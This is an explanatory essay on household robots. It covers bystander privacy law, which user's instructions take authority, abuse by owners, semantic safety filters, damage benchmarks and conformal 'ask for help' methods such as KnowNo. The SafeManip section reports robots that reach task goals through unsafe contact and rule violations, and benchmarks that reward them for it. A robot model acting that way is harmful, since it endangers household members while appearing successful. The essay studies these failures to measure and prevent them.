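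The main objection is that bystanders never agreed to this bargain. Unlike an Uber passenger, who gets a ride in exchange for some privacy, a guest at the table gives up privacy so that her host's robot can improve. A doorbell camera stays at the door, and a guest can usually see when someone points a phone at her, so the fact that guests already put up with these devices is weak support for the bargain.

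This objection shows that the buyer's agreement doesn't cover everyone, but companies need not stop learning from recordings made in homes. 1X could exclude any recording that includes the image or voice of anyone who has not agreed. That would remove some of the examples of toddlers and guests that a robot needs to learn to move safely around them. Makers can get many of those examples from paid volunteer families and staged scenes, where they can properly ask everyone for consent. This is slower and more expensive than collecting data from customers, and the companies should bear the expense.

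### What the law covers

The GDPR does not apply to a "purely personal or household activity". This exemption probably covers an owner who uses a robot's camera to check on the kitchen. But in the *Ryneš* case of 2014, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a man could not rely on it for a security camera that also filmed the public footpath outside his house. A robot that films through an open front door might raise the same issue. It is less clear how the exemption applies to an owner who films a cleaner at work.

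The exemption does not cover the company. A maker that trains its model on recordings from homes does so for its own purposes and needs a legal basis for using the data of everyone recorded. That basis could be, for example, consent or "legitimate interests", which requires the company to weigh its needs against the rights of the people recorded. A maker would find it hard to justify using toddlers' data under legitimate interests, because the GDPR gives children's interests particular protection. Health data, which a labelled pill organiser may reveal, need a further justification, such as explicit consent. Consent is also doubtful under the GDPR if a company makes it a condition of a service that doesn't need the data. 1X has promised that NEO works without sharing, which makes it difficult for the company to claim that training data are necessary. According to Jang and colleagues, NEO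 will not reach markets outside the United States until 2027, so European regulators have had little occasion to test how these rules apply.

American law is patchier. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires companies to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information online from a child under 13. The Federal Trade Commission amended the rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply. The amended rule adds biometric identifiers, such as faceprints and voiceprints, to the definition of personal information and bars companies from keeping children's data indefinitely. Companies must also get a parent's separate consent before disclosing a child's data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The commission said disclosure to train AI is not integral. A company that trains its own model can avoid the separate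 consent requirement but still needs the parent's basic consent.

COPPA has a larger gap for general household robots because it applies only to services directed to children and to companies with actual knowledge that they are collecting a child's data. It clearly covers toy robots. The maker of a laundry robot could argue that it sells to adults and doesn't know who is in the room, though that argument weakens once one of its employees has seen a toddler through the robot's cameras. 1X states that it does not knowingly collect personal information from children, but that statement is in a policy about its website. COPPA does not protect children aged 13 or over.

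Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, the best-known biometric law in the country, requires a company to obtain a written release before it collects a scan of someone's face geometry or a voiceprint, and people can sue for $1,000 or more. *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* shows that a purchaser's agreement may count for little. A mother bought a theme park pass online for her 14-year-old son, and the park took his thumbprint when he arrived. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court let the family sue without showing any harm beyond the violation itself. The law has already affected household robots. According to TechRadar, Sony could not sell its Aibo robot dog in Illinois because of the dog's face recognition. Texas also requires consent, but only the state's attorney general can enforce the Texas law.

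These laws matter to guests because a robot that recognises its owner by face has to compare every face it detects with the owner's, so it may scan a guest's face just to rule out a match. Ordinary video without face recognition usually falls outside the Illinois law. California may give overheard speech some protection, because it forbids recording a confidential conversation without the consent of everyone in it, but it is unclear how courts would apply that rule to a household robot.

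People also tend to overestimate their legal protection. Bell and colleagues found that participants expected HIPAA, the American health privacy law, to cover a robot used for medical purposes. HIPAA mainly binds healthcare providers and insurers and does not currently cover these robots. A company that sees a pill organiser while its robot clears a table has no duty under HIPAA to keep that information confidential.

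### Giving bystanders a say

The participants in that study wanted controls they could touch and indicators of data collection. A good indicator should show separately when the robot is recording, when it is sending data out of the home and when a person is watching. It should use words or plain symbols, not a colour code. *Averting Robot Eyes* (Kaminski, Rueben and colleagues, 2017) considers robots that look away or cover their eyes to protect privacy. The gesture is easy to understand, but it would mislead people if other sensors kept recording, so a robot should use it only when it has stopped recording altogether.

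A guest mode could protect visitors more. While it is on, the robot would process images and speech on board, store no memories of the visitors, make no faceprints and send nothing for training. The host could switch it on before dinner, or the robot could offer it when opening the door. Anyone in the room should be able to start it by asking, and it should stay on until the guests leave. It would require no account or face recognition. The owner would lose a little convenience, and the maker would lose some data.

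Separate permissions would help residents in the same way. An owner should be able to agree separately to on-board processing, stored memories, diagnostic logs, remote sessions and training. Training should be off by default, because bystanders can't change a setting they never see. Some requests are best made when the need arises. *For You, Not for Everyone* describes a study of robot-assisted coaching in which asking for the user's approval before sharing information with a human coach was associated with greater trust. A household robot could likewise ask the buyer before mentioning her sister to anyone.

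People without accounts must also be able to withdraw consent. A guest could tell the robot to forget the last hour, and it would delete its recordings from that hour and pass the request to the maker. But if the robot had just dropped a jug on her foot, the recording would also be evidence. A reasonable compromise would be to seal recordings of accidents, so that nobody could browse them or use them for training, and delete them after a fixed period unless someone made a claim.

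### Whose instructions count

A guest who can ask the robot for a glass of water might also ask it to go into the study, which the owner has put off limits. Most VLAs cannot reliably treat these requests differently, because nothing in their input shows who has the authority to change a rule.

In *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026), Tsai, Lyu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, propose giving the model two separate inputs. One contains the task the current user wants done. The other contains the protections, which specify what the robot must preserve, who set each requirement and who may change it. A guest may request a task but may not change an owner's restriction. If the owner has put the study off limits and a guest asks the robot to fetch something from it, the robot treats this as a valid request that it can't carry out. A warning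 label or the robot's own observations can trigger a protection but can't change it. Any exception the owner allows must be narrow, so that opening the study for an afternoon doesn't weaken any other rule.

The researchers suggest that separate encoders inside the model could keep the inputs apart, while a check outside the model controls who may change a protection. They have not built this system, and they acknowledge that the distinction might be lost through further training or long interactions. The external check seems more dependable because a guest can't get past it by being persuasive. It must identify who is speaking, but voice recognition would bring back the biometric problem, so a code or a confirmation in the owner's app would be better for important changes.

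Tsai and colleagues limit their proposal to physical harm and mostly leave privacy aside. Applied to privacy as it stands, the proposal would give the owner too much power, because a guest who asked the robot not to film her would count as trying to change the owner's settings. A fairer rule would let anyone tighten the protections that concern their own body or data, but let only an authorised person loosen the household's rules. A guest could then stop the robot from recording her, but could not send it into a study that the household had made off limits. The rule also needs limits for safety. If a guest asks for privacy while the robot is carrying a full jug past a toddler, the robot should put the jug down before turning off its camera.

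Two residents with equal authority can also disagree. If one adult wants the robot to remember conversations and the other doesn't, the robot should follow the more private choice for conversations they both take part in. If their instructions about chores conflict, it can tell them so and wait for them to agree.

### When the owner is the threat

All of these rules depend on the owner meaning well, and some owners will use the robot to control a partner. *Are Smart Home Devices Abandoning IPV Victims?* (2020) treats abuse through smart-home devices as a distinct problem in intimate partner violence, and a robot can also move around and handle objects. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) cites Winkle and Mulvihill (2024), who describe how an abuser could use a robot as an avatar to act and watch on his behalf, or could damage a robot that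 his victim cherishes. This work is about possible abuse and does not count actual cases. There seem to be no reports of an abuser using a humanoid in this way.

Such an owner would not need to hack anything, because he could watch, speak and act through NEO with 1X's app. *Same violence, different answer* (2026) reviews research on phones and location services, which finds that an abuser whom the victim trusts needs only ordinary interfaces. He seldom calls his behavior control, and is more likely to call it love, worry or protection. A robot would interpret "Let me know if she goes out, she hasn't been well" as a considerate request.

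1X's main privacy measures don't address this danger. A 1X employee needs the owner's approval to look through the robot's cameras, but the owner can do so without asking anyone. It is also unclear whether NEO's ear rings change colour when the owner connects. A system that gives the owner's rules special authority could make matters worse by enforcing an order to keep his partner away from the front door.

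Sensible social rules can fail in an abusive relationship. *LUDIUS* counts telling a roommate whether someone is home as an ordinary interaction that a good robot should allow. This is usually true between roommates, but a controlling partner could ask the same question twenty times a day. A robot can't reliably identify abuse from such requests, and a wrong accusation could also do harm.

The better protections therefore don't require identifying who is abusive. Every adult resident should have an account with equal privacy rights, whoever paid for the robot. The robot should announce any remote viewing, including the owner's, and no setting should disable the announcement. It should also keep a record of remote viewing that every resident can read and nobody can erase. Anyone in the home should be able to close a shutter or switch the robot off by hand, and no owner should be able to make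 it restrain someone or block a door. A victim might still be afraid to use the switch, because her partner would notice that the video had stopped.

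## Recognising danger to people, animals and property

A robot has to carry out orders without hurting anyone or breaking anything, whoever gives them. The traditional safeguard is collision avoidance, in which software maps the surroundings in three dimensions and allows only movements where the robot's arm and body touch nothing they shouldn't. This protects a jug in the arm's way, but it does much less against semantic hazards, which depend on what things are and how they are related.

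Tsai and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord is caught around the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of a table. Even if the robot keeps its arm well clear of the pitcher, the cord will drag the pitcher onto the floor. Experience with lamps and pitchers doesn't help if the robot doesn't notice that these two are connected. If it can't see where the cord runs, it should look from another angle or ask before lifting the lamp.

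### Validity and viability

The Berkeley researchers want household robots to keep to their safety requirements in situations nobody anticipated, even when they can't finish the task. They divide this into two conditions. Protection validity means that the robot is following the right constraints, given its surroundings and what has happened so far. Protection viability means that the robot still has a way to satisfy those constraints.

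"Keep the arm away from the pitcher" is not a valid constraint for the lamp, because it ignores the cord. Viability usually fails because the robot recognises a constraint too late. For example, it may correctly register that a full jug must stay upright only when it is already swinging the jug so fast that any stop will spill the water. One change can also undermine both conditions. If the robot plans to put the jug on the nearest chair if interrupted, and the dog jumps onto that chair, the robot needs a new constraint and a new plan.

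A robot can act unsafely because it misreads the context. It may carry an empty cup over a laptop, but it should not carry a full one there. A metal cup is harmless on a shelf but dangerous in a microwave.

A robot can also miss a danger because it loses track of what happened earlier. Suppose a robot wipes up spilled paint with a dark cloth and is interrupted while rinsing it. Later, someone asks the robot to wipe a light-coloured chair. The folded cloth looks clean and is marked "cleaned" in the robot's task record, but nobody has checked it, and the robot may smear paint over the chair. Tsai and colleagues argue that the robot should not reuse the cloth until it has verified that that cloth is clean, or until someone with the authority to do so lifts the restriction. Existing robot memory systems may discard a fact once it stops being useful for the current task, which is a poor rule here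 because the paint on the cloth matters only for the next task.

The paper is a position paper without experiments, so it can't show how often robots make these mistakes. It proposes tests, such as giving a robot the same scene after different cleaning histories and measuring how much washable paint ends up on white fabric. The argument that components need testing together is convincing even without data, since a planner, a monitor and a controller can all work as designed while relying on the same outdated picture of the room. But a robot that keeps every restriction until it has fresh evidence will rewash clean cloths and pester its owners, so it should reserve this strictness for things that could do real damage.

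### From a scene to a limit on movement

A robot's low-level controller can't apply a rule such as "don't carry water over the laptop" until it has been translated into limits on position and speed. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety filter that does this for a robot arm. The system first combines 50 to 200 camera and depth images into a three-dimensional map, in which each object is a labelled cloud of points. For each object, it then asks GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, where the arm must not take whatever it is holding, whether it should approach the object slowly, and whether it must keep its load level.

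To enforce "not above the laptop", the software copies the laptop's points, moves the copies up beyond the arm's reach and fits a smooth shape around the whole column. From this shape it calculates a number, h, for every position of the gripper. The number is positive outside the column, zero on its surface and negative inside. The filter then permits only movements that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is a function that equals zero when h is zero and increases with h. Far from the column, h is large and is allowed to fall quickly, so the gripper can approach fast. At the surface, h isn't allowed to fall at all, so the gripper can't enter. Engineers call h a control barrier function. A flatter α makes the robot approach more slowly. In one demonstration, the researchers replaced h² with h²/4, which cut the permitted rate of approach to a quarter at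 any given h. The filter runs 45 times a second and picks the joint speeds that meet every limit and are closest to the commanded ones. It works the same way whether the commands come from a person or a trained model.

The researchers tested the filter on 40 teleoperated movements. When the arm carried a cup of water around some books, it broke a constraint 70 percent of the time without a filter and 65 percent of the time with ordinary collision avoidance. With the semantic filter, it broke no constraints in any scene. In a real kitchen, the filter also stopped trained models from putting a metal cup in a microwave or a pressurised spray can on a stove.

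Brunke and colleagues counted violations against rules that their own system had generated, so the perfect score shows only that the filter enforces its rules, not that the rules are right. They checked the rules separately against a list of more than 50 correct constraints. The better of two ways of questioning GPT-4o found 99 percent of them, but 40 percent of the constraints it produced were wrong. Most of these errors would make the robot needlessly restrictive, which is the better way to err. The scenes were also static, and the question to GPT-4o named the object in the gripper as, for example, a "cup of water", so the model did not have to work out whether the cup was full.

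*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes CORE, a system for robots that move through buildings they have never mapped. A vision-language model examines the camera image and writes rules using four spatial terms, "on", "near", "around" and "between". It might mark the area around a wet-floor sign or the gap between traffic cones as unsafe. A second model outlines these objects in the image. The software then widens the outline for "around", or fills in the space for "between", and uses depth measurements to project the result onto a floor grid of 20-centimetre squares. A square counts as safe if at least half the observations of it were safe. The edge of the safe squares becomes a barrier like the one around the laptop.

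Half of the test tasks deliberately steered the robot towards a hazard, and the other half were harmless. In 60 simulated runs, CORE prevented 93 percent of the unsafe movements. A version with rules written in advance prevented 17 percent, and collision avoidance alone prevented none. The team then ran 30 trials with a four-legged Spot robot in a laboratory. CORE correctly handled 13 of the 15 hazardous runs and 13 of the 15 harmless ones. The failures came from misreading the scene or putting the boundary in the wrong place, not from failing to enforce it. Fifteen hazardous runs are too few to give a reliable failure rate, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 40 percent.

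CORE can also react too slowly. The model took about four seconds to analyse an image, and in some simulated runs it recognised the hazard too late to prevent the unsafe movement. A smaller model needed about half the time but identified unsafe areas correctly in only 67 percent of test images, compared with 85 percent for the larger one. Ravichandran and colleagues offer a mathematical guarantee that at least 90 percent of journeys will be safe, but it assumes that the robot starts with 4 metres of safe space around it and detects each unsafe area before entering it. Few kitchens have that much room, and a safe area can become unsafe if a dog lies down in it.

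As described, neither system would protect the pitcher from the lamp cord. They limit where the robot or its gripper may go, but they don't represent one object pulling another.

### Fragile property

Robots that recognise every object in a room can still break things, because much of what makes an object fragile is invisible. Tsai and colleagues point out that a hot glass may look almost identical to a cold one. A robot needs only the glass's shape and position to hand it to someone, so it could do the task correctly and still burn the person. Cameras can see the water in a clear jug but not the coffee in a travel mug. Many depth sensors miss clear glass and measure the surface behind it. A hairline crack or a glued handle may not show up at all.

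Sentimental value is even harder to detect. A chipped mug might be rubbish, or it might be the last thing someone has from her mother. Sensors can't detect the difference, so the household has to tell the robot. Owners should be able to mark objects the robot must never handle, and the robot should leave ornaments alone until someone permits it to move them. The rule for throwing things away should be stricter than the rule for moving them, because an owner can put a misplaced mug back on its shelf but may not be able to recover one that has been thrown away.

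Touch and force sensing fill some of these gaps. A wrist force sensor can weigh a jug once the robot has lifted it slightly, and a litre of water adds a kilogram. Fingertip sensors can detect when a glass begins to slip, so the hand can tighten its grip a little without crushing the glass. A temperature sensor could detect the hot glass. Force sensing might also help with the lamp, because a taut cord resists, and a robot that stops at unexpected resistance might avoid toppling the pitcher.

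The robot gets all of this information only after touching something, except temperature, which an infrared sensor can measure from a distance. If a cracked glass gives way in its hand, the robot feels it only once the glass has broken. A robot should therefore begin with a small, slow movement whenever it handles an unfamiliar object. Its software also has to use the readings. Vargas notes that NEO's hands have tactile sensors but still need reliable autonomy before they can handle everyday chores. Research competitions don't always encourage the use of such readings. According to Tsai and colleagues, robots in the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in simulated household tasks, get colour images, depth and the state of their own joints but no temperature readings, even though the simulator can represent temperature.

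### Measuring damage

Most tests of household robots record only whether the robot finished the task. A robot that opens a cupboard by wrenching the door therefore scores as well as one that opens it gently. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, add a measure of damage to two existing simulators. Every object, and the robot itself, starts with a health of 100 and loses points as it suffers harm. In simplified notation, the mechanical damage at each moment is

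damage = k × max(a × F₁ + b × F₂ − T, 0)

F₁ is the contact force along the direction in which the object is accelerating, as in a knock or a fall. F₂ is the force in other directions, as when a hand squeezes the object or pushes it against a wall. The weights a and b depend on how well the object tolerates each force. A paper cup survives a drop better than a squeeze, so b would be larger than a. T is the load below which no harm occurs, and k sets how fast damage builds up above it. An egg has a low T and a high k. Heat damage grows with every degree outside the object's safe range, and water damage grows with the amount of liquid touching the object beyond a set tolerance.

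The researchers used this measure to test GR00T, a VLA from the chip company Nvidia, with no extra training for the tasks.

| Simulated task | Completed | Completed without damage |
|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave door | 92% | 4% |
| Turn on a microwave | 92% | 12% |
| Turn on a stove | 88% | 8% |
| Open a cupboard-style single door | 92% | 32% |
| Move an object from counter to microwave | 20% | 20% |

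Any damage, however minor, disqualified a run from the last column, so GR00T's figures there don't show how severe the damage was. Some of it was more than trivial, as average health in the microwave-door task was only 34 out of 100.

Developers can also use the score to train safer robots. Balaji and colleagues discarded every demonstration in which an object's health fell below 95 and trained a model on the rest. They compared it on a real arm with a model trained on demonstrations that people had recorded without seeing the damage score. The arm had to shelve a cereal box near fragile items and pour water near a laptop. The model trained on the filtered demonstrations behaved unsafely in 15 percent of trials, compared with 75 percent for the other model, and completed slightly more tasks. This is a large improvement, but each model had only 20 trials and received the objects' positions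 directly instead of finding them with a camera.

The measure's formulas only approximate how things break, and someone has to enter each object's tolerances by hand. It doesn't score injuries to people or animals, and it would give the mother's mug the same health as any other mug.

### Breaking rules on the way to success

A robot can endanger people without damaging anything. If it handles raw chicken and then a clean salad bowl, it may make the family ill. Each action is harmless by itself, so a safety test has to consider their order. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, notes that several recent safety tests mainly check one moment at a time, which limits their ability to detect such errors.

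Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SafeManip*, write their rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. One rule requires that whenever the robot grasps an object, the grip stays stable until release. Another forbids contact with clean things after contamination until the robot has sanitised whatever is contaminated. The rules fall into eight categories:

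- collisions and other unsafe contact
- stability of the grip
- stability of objects after release
- cross-contamination
- conditions for starting an action, such as an empty burner before putting down a pan
- recovery after hitting a door or drawer
- keeping liquids and objects in their containers
- access to enclosed spaces, such as not reaching into a half-open drawer

Software monitors check each run against these rules and divide the number of violations by the number of times a rule applied, so that a robot doesn't appear safe just because it barely moved. The researchers tested seven models on up to 90 simulated tasks, running each task 50 times.

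Robots broke rules even in successful runs, but failed runs had between 1.7 and 7 times as many violations per occasion. In the kitchen simulator, the rate rose from about 3 violations per 100 occasions in the shortest tasks to 7.5 in the longest, which is a concern for long household tasks such as clearing the table. When robots plated and served food, the successful runs had more violations (about 10 per 100 occasions) than all runs together (about 6). Huang and colleagues conclude that robots sometimes reached the goal through unsafe contact, and a test that recorded only success would have scored those runs as highly as safe ones.

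The monitors read exact positions, contacts and contamination from the simulator. A real robot has to infer these from noisy sensors. The contamination rule therefore doesn't yet solve the problem of the painted cloth, because the robot still needs a way to tell whether the cloth is clean.

### Recognising a hazard and acting on it

ASIMOV, a benchmark from Google DeepMind, tests a model on an earlier step, judging what would be dangerous. It draws its scenarios from real scenes and hospital injury reports, and an upgraded version in September 2025 added questions about video. Hospital reports are a good source because they describe real accidents in homes, including ones a designer might never imagine. However, answering the questions doesn't involve moving anything, so a high score doesn't show that a robot would behave safely.

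A model can identify a hazard and still plan unsafely. AgentSafe, a 2025 benchmark that gives dangerous instructions to simulated household agents, found such failures. Making a model spell out its reasoning seems to help. When Ravichandran and colleagues stopped CORE's model from generating an explanation before writing its rules, its accuracy fell from 85 to 77 percent for unsafe areas and from 91 to 61 percent for safe ones. But the system must still turn a correct explanation into a correctly placed boundary, and CORE failed most often at this step on the real robot.

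There is some evidence that more capable models could solve these problems without separate safeguards. Abbo, Lenaerts and Belpaeme (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models for Real-Time Situated Reasoning*, connected GPT-4o to a small wheeled robot that simulated a vacuum cleaner in a living room. Although nobody had written a rule about dogs, the model advised against cleaning when a dog was moving around nearby, because the robot might hurt the dog and the noise might frighten it. It also postponed cleaning while someone watched a film, but not while someone used a phone. Abbo and colleagues observed only a few situations and did not measure success rates, and they report problems with consistency and delay. Still, collision avoidance lacks this kind of judgement, and newer models would probably do better.

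In *SafeManip*, the models that succeeded more often on simple tabletop tasks also broke fewer rules per occasion, almost without exception. On the more complex kitchen tasks, the more successful models tended to break more rules, though with only five models this could be chance. Kitchen tasks are closer to what a household robot will do, so it would be unwise to assume that safety will improve automatically with skill.

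Tsai and colleagues answer the objection by separating the ability to finish a task from the ability to stop safely. A robot that cannot deliver a hot drink may still be able to put the cup down away from people, but developers who train only for completed deliveries may never teach it to do so. More capable robots will also attempt harder chores, which will bring them into more dangerous situations.

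Better models will probably fix many errors of validity, such as missing the lamp cord. But they can't detect heat from an ordinary photograph, and a model that takes seconds to respond can't catch a slipping glass. A separate filter is worth having because it reacts quickly and engineers can test it independently. If a language model writes the filter's rules, though, those rules will contain the model's mistakes. Makers should therefore add a few fixed limits that no model can relax, such as a maximum speed near people and a maximum gripping force. These limits will sometimes make the robot slow or leave a jar unopened, which is acceptable in a home with a toddler.

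## Deciding to ask before acting

A robot that leaves a jar unopened because of a limit on its grip can still be useful if it asks someone to loosen the lid. Asking before acting is the cheapest safeguard a household robot has, since nothing has moved yet and somebody in the room often knows the answer. It is also hard to get right. A robot that rarely asks will sooner or later throw out the wrong mug, and one that asks all the time will teach its owners to say yes without listening. (Once the arm is moving, the robot needs alarms as well as questions.)

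### Four reasons to ask

A robot told to clear the kitchen table may need help for at least four reasons, and each calls for a different question.

| Reason | Example | A question that would help |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction is ambiguous | "Clear" could mean wash the jug or put it away full | "Should the jug go in the fridge or the dishwasher?" |
| The scene is uncertain | The robot can't see inside a travel mug | "Is there anything in the grey mug?" |
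| The robot lacks the skill | The full jug is too heavy for a safe grip | "I can't lift this jug safely. Could you move it?" |
| The robot lacks permission | A guest wants some letters taken to the study, which is off limits | To the owner: "May I go into the study to leave these letters?" |

A robot gains nothing by asking the wrong one of these questions. If it can't lift the jug, for example, learning that the jug belongs in the fridge doesn't help.

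*Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction* (Sun, Weber and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes ambiguity from vagueness. Someone who says "pick up the apple" when there are several usually has one in mind, so identifying that apple resolves the ambiguity. "Clean this table thoroughly" offers no such set of meanings to choose from, because "thoroughly" has no exact threshold. The robot would do better to clean the table and then ask whether the result is good enough. Sun and colleagues also describe an earlier planner, OSSA, which considers the state of each object. Told to clear a table, it stores a whole apple in a cabinet but asks for more information about a cut one.

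A robot that is unsure what it is seeing should often look again before asking a question. *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026) describes a robot that gathers new views of the scene and bases its questions on them. A robot can turn its head without taking anyone's attention, but if it searches other rooms for a missing mug, it also records those rooms. If looking again doesn't help, the robot needs to ask a person for help.

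### How KnowNo sets its threshold

Most recent work on when a robot should ask builds on KnowNo, a system from Princeton University and Google DeepMind. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of the system on real robot arms. Its planner is a language model that receives the instruction and a written description of the scene. The model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then has to pick a letter, and the software reads the probability the model assigns to each one. Comparing letters avoids the bias of comparing whole sentences, whose probabilities depend heavily on their length.

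These probabilities are unreliable by themselves, because a language model can assign 90 percent to an answer that is wrong far more often than one time in ten. KnowNo corrects for this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to set a threshold with a stated error rate. The past cases, or calibration cases, are tasks for which a person has marked the right option. Each one gets a score:

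score = 1 − (probability the model gave to the right option)

A high score means that the model gave the right option little credit. With N calibration cases and a tolerated error rate ε, the software sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes as its threshold, q, the score at position

k = (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up

For a new task, the robot forms a prediction set of every option whose probability is at least 1 − q. If the set contains exactly one option, the robot acts on it. Otherwise, it asks for help.

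Suppose there are 99 calibration cases and the error target is 10 percent. Then k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.75, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.25. Suppose the planner gives 0.48 to putting the jug in the fridge, 0.40 to emptying it into the sink, 0.07 to leaving it on the table and 0.05 to something else. The robot keeps the first two and asks the owner which one they want. If the fridge had received 0.80, it would have been the only option left, and the robot would have gone ahead without asking.

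If the new task comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 positions when all the scores are sorted together. The score therefore has at least a 90 percent chance of being no higher than the threshold, in which case the set includes the right option. This holds however poor the model's probabilities are, but a poor model produces larger sets, so the robot asks more questions. When Ren and colleagues replaced their main model with the older GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E, KnowNo still met its target for choosing correctly but needed help in 86 percent of tasks, up from 67 percent.

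In a task with several steps, each choice affects what the robot faces next. KnowNo therefore scores the whole sequence by the step where the right option received the lowest probability, so that the error target covers the complete task. The researchers used 400 calibration cases. Labeling them took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones. They also tightened the threshold slightly, to be 99 percent confident that calibrating on their particular set of cases would meet the error target.

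### What the robots did

In one experiment, a robot arm sorted three toy food items on a table to suit a simulated person who liked eggs and fruit and disliked sweets. The planner received only some of these preferences. The error target was 25 percent, and each method that asked for help had 50 trials. In another experiment, a mobile robot in an office kitchen put things in drawers, bins or a microwave, with an error target of 15 percent. For some instructions, a wrong guess was dangerous, such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when there was a plastic bowl and a metal one.

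Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a robot that never asked and with a simpler rule, Simple Set, which adds options, most probable first, until their total probability passes a fixed level. They adjusted Simple Set to choose correctly about as often as KnowNo.

| Experiment and method | Chose correctly | Completed the task | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy food, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
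| Toy food, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Toy food, no help | 41% | 38% | never |
| Office kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Office kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Office kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | never |

Asking nearly doubled the success rate with the toy food, and KnowNo asked fewer questions than the simpler rule for the same accuracy. It met its targets for choosing correctly in both settings. The threshold limits only wrong choices, though, and the robot completed just 76 percent of the kitchen tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct choice, for example by dropping a bowl.

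The robot also asked for help often. In the toy food trials, it needed help at least once 92 percent of the time, though each trial had only three items. It asked at 58 percent of steps, and at that rate a robot that moved 60 objects a day would ask about 35 questions. It should ask fewer on an ordinary day, because the researchers chose these tasks for their ambiguity. But they also accepted an error in a quarter of the trials, and a stricter target would have meant more questions.

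### What a 10 percent error rate permits

At 20 tasks a day, an error rate of 10 percent allows two errors a day on average. Some would be harmless, because when the set contains several options and none is right, the person can say so and the robot stops. The dangerous errors occur when only one option remains, it is wrong, and the robot acts on it without asking. The method does not ensure that errors are spread evenly between these cases. If a robot asks about half its tasks, up to a fifth of the tasks it does without asking could be wrong while its overall error rate stays at 10 percent.

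*DROM* (2026) uses conformal prediction to match requests to a robot arm's skills. It treated 230 of 750 test requests as certain, but it was wrong about 31 of them, or about one in seven. Ten of these needed several steps, and it chose the wrong skill for the other 21. DROM passes uncertain requests to a language model instead of a person, and the model classified only 75 percent of them correctly. A maker might do the same to spare its customers interruptions, but the robot would then get about a quarter of its uncertain requests wrong, and no one in the house would know that it had been uncertain.

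The error rate is also an average over tasks like the calibration cases, so a threshold set in a maker's test kitchen is a poor guide to a home where people leave tablets next to the sugar. Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could collect its calibration cases in the home, with the owner telling it each time what they really meant. At 20 tasks a day, collecting 400 cases would take 20 days, which is a lot of work for someone who bought a robot to save effort. The cases would also stop matching the household when a baby starts to crawl or a grandparent moves in. Makers that release new models every few months would have to recalibrate each time, because a changed planner gives different probabilities.

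The right option may also be missing from the list. KnowNo's fifth option covers this in principle, since it lets the person supply the answer. But the robot asks only if the model gives that option enough probability or fails to settle on another. If the planner misses the lamp cord around the pitcher, it will list four ways to move the lamp and assign high probability to one of them. The KnowNo paper acknowledges that its guarantee assumes a correct description of the objects in the scene. Sun and colleagues add that KnowNo overlooks vagueness, which makes it unclear what the right option would be.

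The most serious limitation is that the error rate counts a wrong bowl and a wrong pill as one error each. Makers could set a stricter target for dangerous tasks, but they would then need far more data. For an error rate of one in a thousand, a robot needs at least 999 calibration cases of that kind of task. With fewer, k is larger than the number of scores, so the robot can't rule out any option and has to ask every time. Few homes will produce 999 examples of a rare and dangerous situation. Conformal prediction is therefore poorly suited to preventing accidents that must almost never happen, though it is reasonable for deciding where the jug goes.

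### Missing skill and missing questions

Researchers have since extended KnowNo. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, mentions work that separates ambiguous instructions from difficult ones and work that revises plans against explicit assumptions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) takes the threshold into account when training the planner, so the planner needs a person's help at fewer steps.

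KnowNo assumes that the robot can carry out whichever step it picks. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop that assumption. Their system generates ten possible movements, predicts their outcomes with a learned simulator, and has a language model describe each outcome. It then uses conformal prediction to select the descriptions that could match the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. If several options remain, the robot asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to guide its arm with a hand controller and learns from the correction.

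One of their instructions was to put a block in the hole on the user's "dominant-hand side". If all ten movements lead to the right-hand hole, an overconfident model will approve one of them. The researchers therefore have the model first list what the user might mean, including the left-hand hole in case the user is left-handed. The model can then detect that none of the ten would suit a left-handed user.

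In tests with a real robot arm, asking about ambiguous instructions raised the success rate by 15 percentage points over a similar system without calibration, or three more successes in 20 trials. When the arm had to put a cup in one of two bins, people had to intervene for about 6 percent of the time steps, compared with 10 percent when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16 percent when the system asked for help based on disagreement between several copies of the control model. However, Yuan and colleagues counted a spoken question as one time step, which understates how much it interrupts someone who is cooking.

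Without such a mechanism, planners rarely ask at all. Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, gave six recent models 6,069 instructions paired with photographs of real scenes. In every case the right response was to withhold action or ask. The instructions fall into eight groups:

- the object isn't there
- several objects fit the description
- the wording leaves out what or where, as in "move that over there"
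- the answer depends on taste, as in "my favorite drink"
- the action is physically impossible
- the robot lacks the necessary sense or ability
- the instruction contradicts itself
- the instruction assumes something false, such as that a monitor is on when it is already off

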